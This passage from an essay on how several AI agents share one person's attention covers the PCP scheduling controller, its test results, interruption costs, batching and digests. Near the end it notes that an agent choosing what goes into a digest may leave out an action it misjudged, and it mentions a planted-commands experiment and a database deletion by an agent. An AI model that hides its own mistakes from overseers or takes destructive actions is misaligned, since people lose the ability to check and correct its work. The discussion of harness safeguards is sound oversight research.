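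Suppose a stalled checkout costs $4 a period and a stalled sales report costs $1. Neither agent can find its answer or do other work, and the person is available half the time. The person should answer the checkout question first. The report then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds $2. PCP estimates the cost of any situation by adding up the cost of each task alone and the extra cost of sharing for every pair of tasks. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

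The estimate is exact when at most two facts are missing. When no search can succeed any more, PCP's result is at most twice the optimum. Checking pairs can miss a bottleneck. Three agents may each have enough work to last until the person has answered any two of them, so no pair appears to conflict, but the third answer still comes late. PCP deals with this by having the person answer a question now whenever waiting looks equally good. When Wang and colleagues reversed that preference, PCP's worst result went from 1.87% to 15.2% above the optimum.

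### How much coordination saves

They tested PCP on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, few enough to calculate the true optimum.

| Rule | Average cost above optimum | Worst case | Average saving from PCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% | |
| Same method without the pairwise delays | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, costliest delay first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
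| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18% to 31% are relative to rules that never weigh searching against asking. Most of the improvement comes from making that comparison. Accounting for the delay that tasks cause each other saved only another 1.1%. In a separate simulation, the saving from accounting for delay grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Someone with three agents can probably do without PCP if each agent weighs searching against asking.

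In the case study, agents running OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol bought supplies for a simulated manager. Each had to choose from four suppliers the cheapest one that could deliver within a time limit the manager hadn't stated. A search returned six documents, most or all of them decoys such as drafts and outdated requirements. The agents made no mistakes in 640 supplier choices. They recognised the real limit in all 91 searches that found it and rejected all 276 document sets that lacked it.

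When the manager was always available, PCP did little or no better than the version without pairwise delays. It helped most when the manager was available a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5, three times as much as an answer. A search then had a 24% chance of success. For one agent alone, success would save a wait of four periods and the cost of an answer, 4.5 in all, so a search was worth 1.08. That is less than it cost, so the agent should ask. If four agents are waiting in line, their waits add up to 40 periods, and removing one agent reduces the total to 24. By the same calculation, the search is then worth about 4, which is more than it cost. PCP searched 3.6 times per group of tasks and cut the cost by 11.2% on average.

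That average comes from ten groups of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27.2%, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but it is close to the 9.4% that the model predicts. These tests show that PCP solves the model well. They don't show that the model describes people well, because the synthetic cases and the simulated manager both follow the model's own assumptions.

### What the model assumes about people

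The controller needs estimates of how likely the fact is to be on record, how good the searches are and how often the person is available. Wang and colleagues tested PCP with wrong values, for example by halving the likelihood that the fact is on record. Its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, though in the worst case it was 10.3% above. A harness can estimate availability from past reply times, as Electric Elves did. It is less clear how an agent could work out that it has a 60% chance of finding a time zone in a project it has never searched.

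Every answer in the model is correct, but a real person's answer can be swayed by the agent's recommendation. In a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) found that 86% of the time, the analysts chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Their choices weren't necessarily wrong, since such decisions often have several reasonable answers. But if an agent asks about the time zone and recommends London, a reply of "London" may reveal little about what the person wanted, in which case the agent has interrupted them only to get its own guess back.

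The model also assumes that the person's fortieth answer has the same quality and cost as the first. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers caught far fewer of the commands after 50 prompts. Each clarifying question might lower the accuracy of every later answer by half a percentage point, which is roughly the decline per warning in the phone experiment. If so, and if a wrong answer cost $50, a question that came before ten others would add $2.50 in expected losses, besides the cost of the interruption. PCP counts the time a question takes from other agents but not how much less carefully the person then answers them, so it would ask too often.

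Perhaps the largest omission is the option of proceeding on a guess. The checkout agent could assume that discounts don't combine, note the assumption and finish the page. If the guess has an 80% chance of being right and changing it later costs $5, guessing costs $1 on average, less than the $3 for an answer in the earlier example. This works only if someone notices a wrong guess before customers do. Wang and colleagues propose adding this option in future work.

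### What a badly timed question costs

In the examples so far, an interruption costs about a dollar, for a minute of a person's time at $60 an hour. That is much too low for someone concentrating on their own work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. At $60 an hour, an interruption costs $10 to $15 in the first case and $30 to $60 in the second. The agent looking for the time zone should therefore search three or four times before disturbing someone who is fixing a bug, and five or six times before disturbing someone who is designing a system.

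Waiting for a better moment can make an interruption less disruptive. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes experiments by Iqbal and Bailey in which holding notifications until a break between tasks reduced frustration and improved reaction times. The best moment depended partly on how relevant the notification was. A harness could use typing patterns to find such moments. The coding assistant in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) holds back suggestions when a developer is typing fast, making many corrections or running into errors.

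Some questions can't wait for a break, and agents are bad at indicating which ones. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer from the company's study, who complained that agents ask for help opening a juice box with as much alarm as for a bleeding finger. Staff there have built an agent that triages other agents' requests. It would need information about how much each delay matters, and the best source is the person who assigned the tasks. They could say at the start that the checkout is holding up a release and the report isn't due until Friday.

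A person can still get too many questions when each agent is limited separately. *Ask Less, Ask Better* gives an agent a budget of attention for each task, but ten agents that are each allowed three questions can still send one person thirty.

### Batches and digests

People often sit down to check on their agents and answer several questions in a row. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't capture this, because it allows only one answer per period. Suppose six questions arrive 20 minutes apart, each takes a minute to answer, and each interruption takes another 12 minutes to recover from. Answering them as they come takes 78 minutes of the person's time. Answering all six when the last one arrives takes 18, but the agents wait a combined five hours. Batching saves an hour of the person's time, so at $60 an hour it is worthwhile if an hour of an agent's waiting costs less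 than $12. Waiting surely costs less than that for a report due on Friday, but it may cost more for a checkout that is losing sales.

Batching also makes it more useful to let agents withdraw questions. An agent can add a question to a silent queue, keep searching, and remove the question if it finds the answer before the person sees it. A harness could also merge duplicates, so that two agents that both need the business-day time zone get it from one answer. Questions about a task's goal are poorly suited to batching, because the agent may build on a wrong assumption while it waits. Batches also should not grow very long. Answering thirty questions in one sitting would save the time needed to recover from separate interruptions, but it might bring back the careless answers that fewer interruptions were supposed to prevent.

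With a digest, the agents go ahead and the person later reads a summary of what they did. The person has no questions to answer and no agent has to wait, but the person finds out about a mistake only after it has happened, so it matters how often they read the digest. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, now lets customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, so a daily digest would arrive in time and a weekly one often wouldn't. Neither would let the person take back an email sent to the wrong client.

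A digest also has to leave out almost all of the agents' output. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long Anthropic's staff would need to read everything their agents produced in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports the figures as 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than twice the hours in a week. An engineer who sets aside half an hour each working day could read about 0.6% of it. If an agent chooses what the engineer reads, it may leave out an action it misjudged, for the same reason that it didn't ask about it. A harness can avoid this by applying fixed rules to the agents' logs, so that every deletion, payment and message to an outsider appears in the digest whether or not the agent thought it important.
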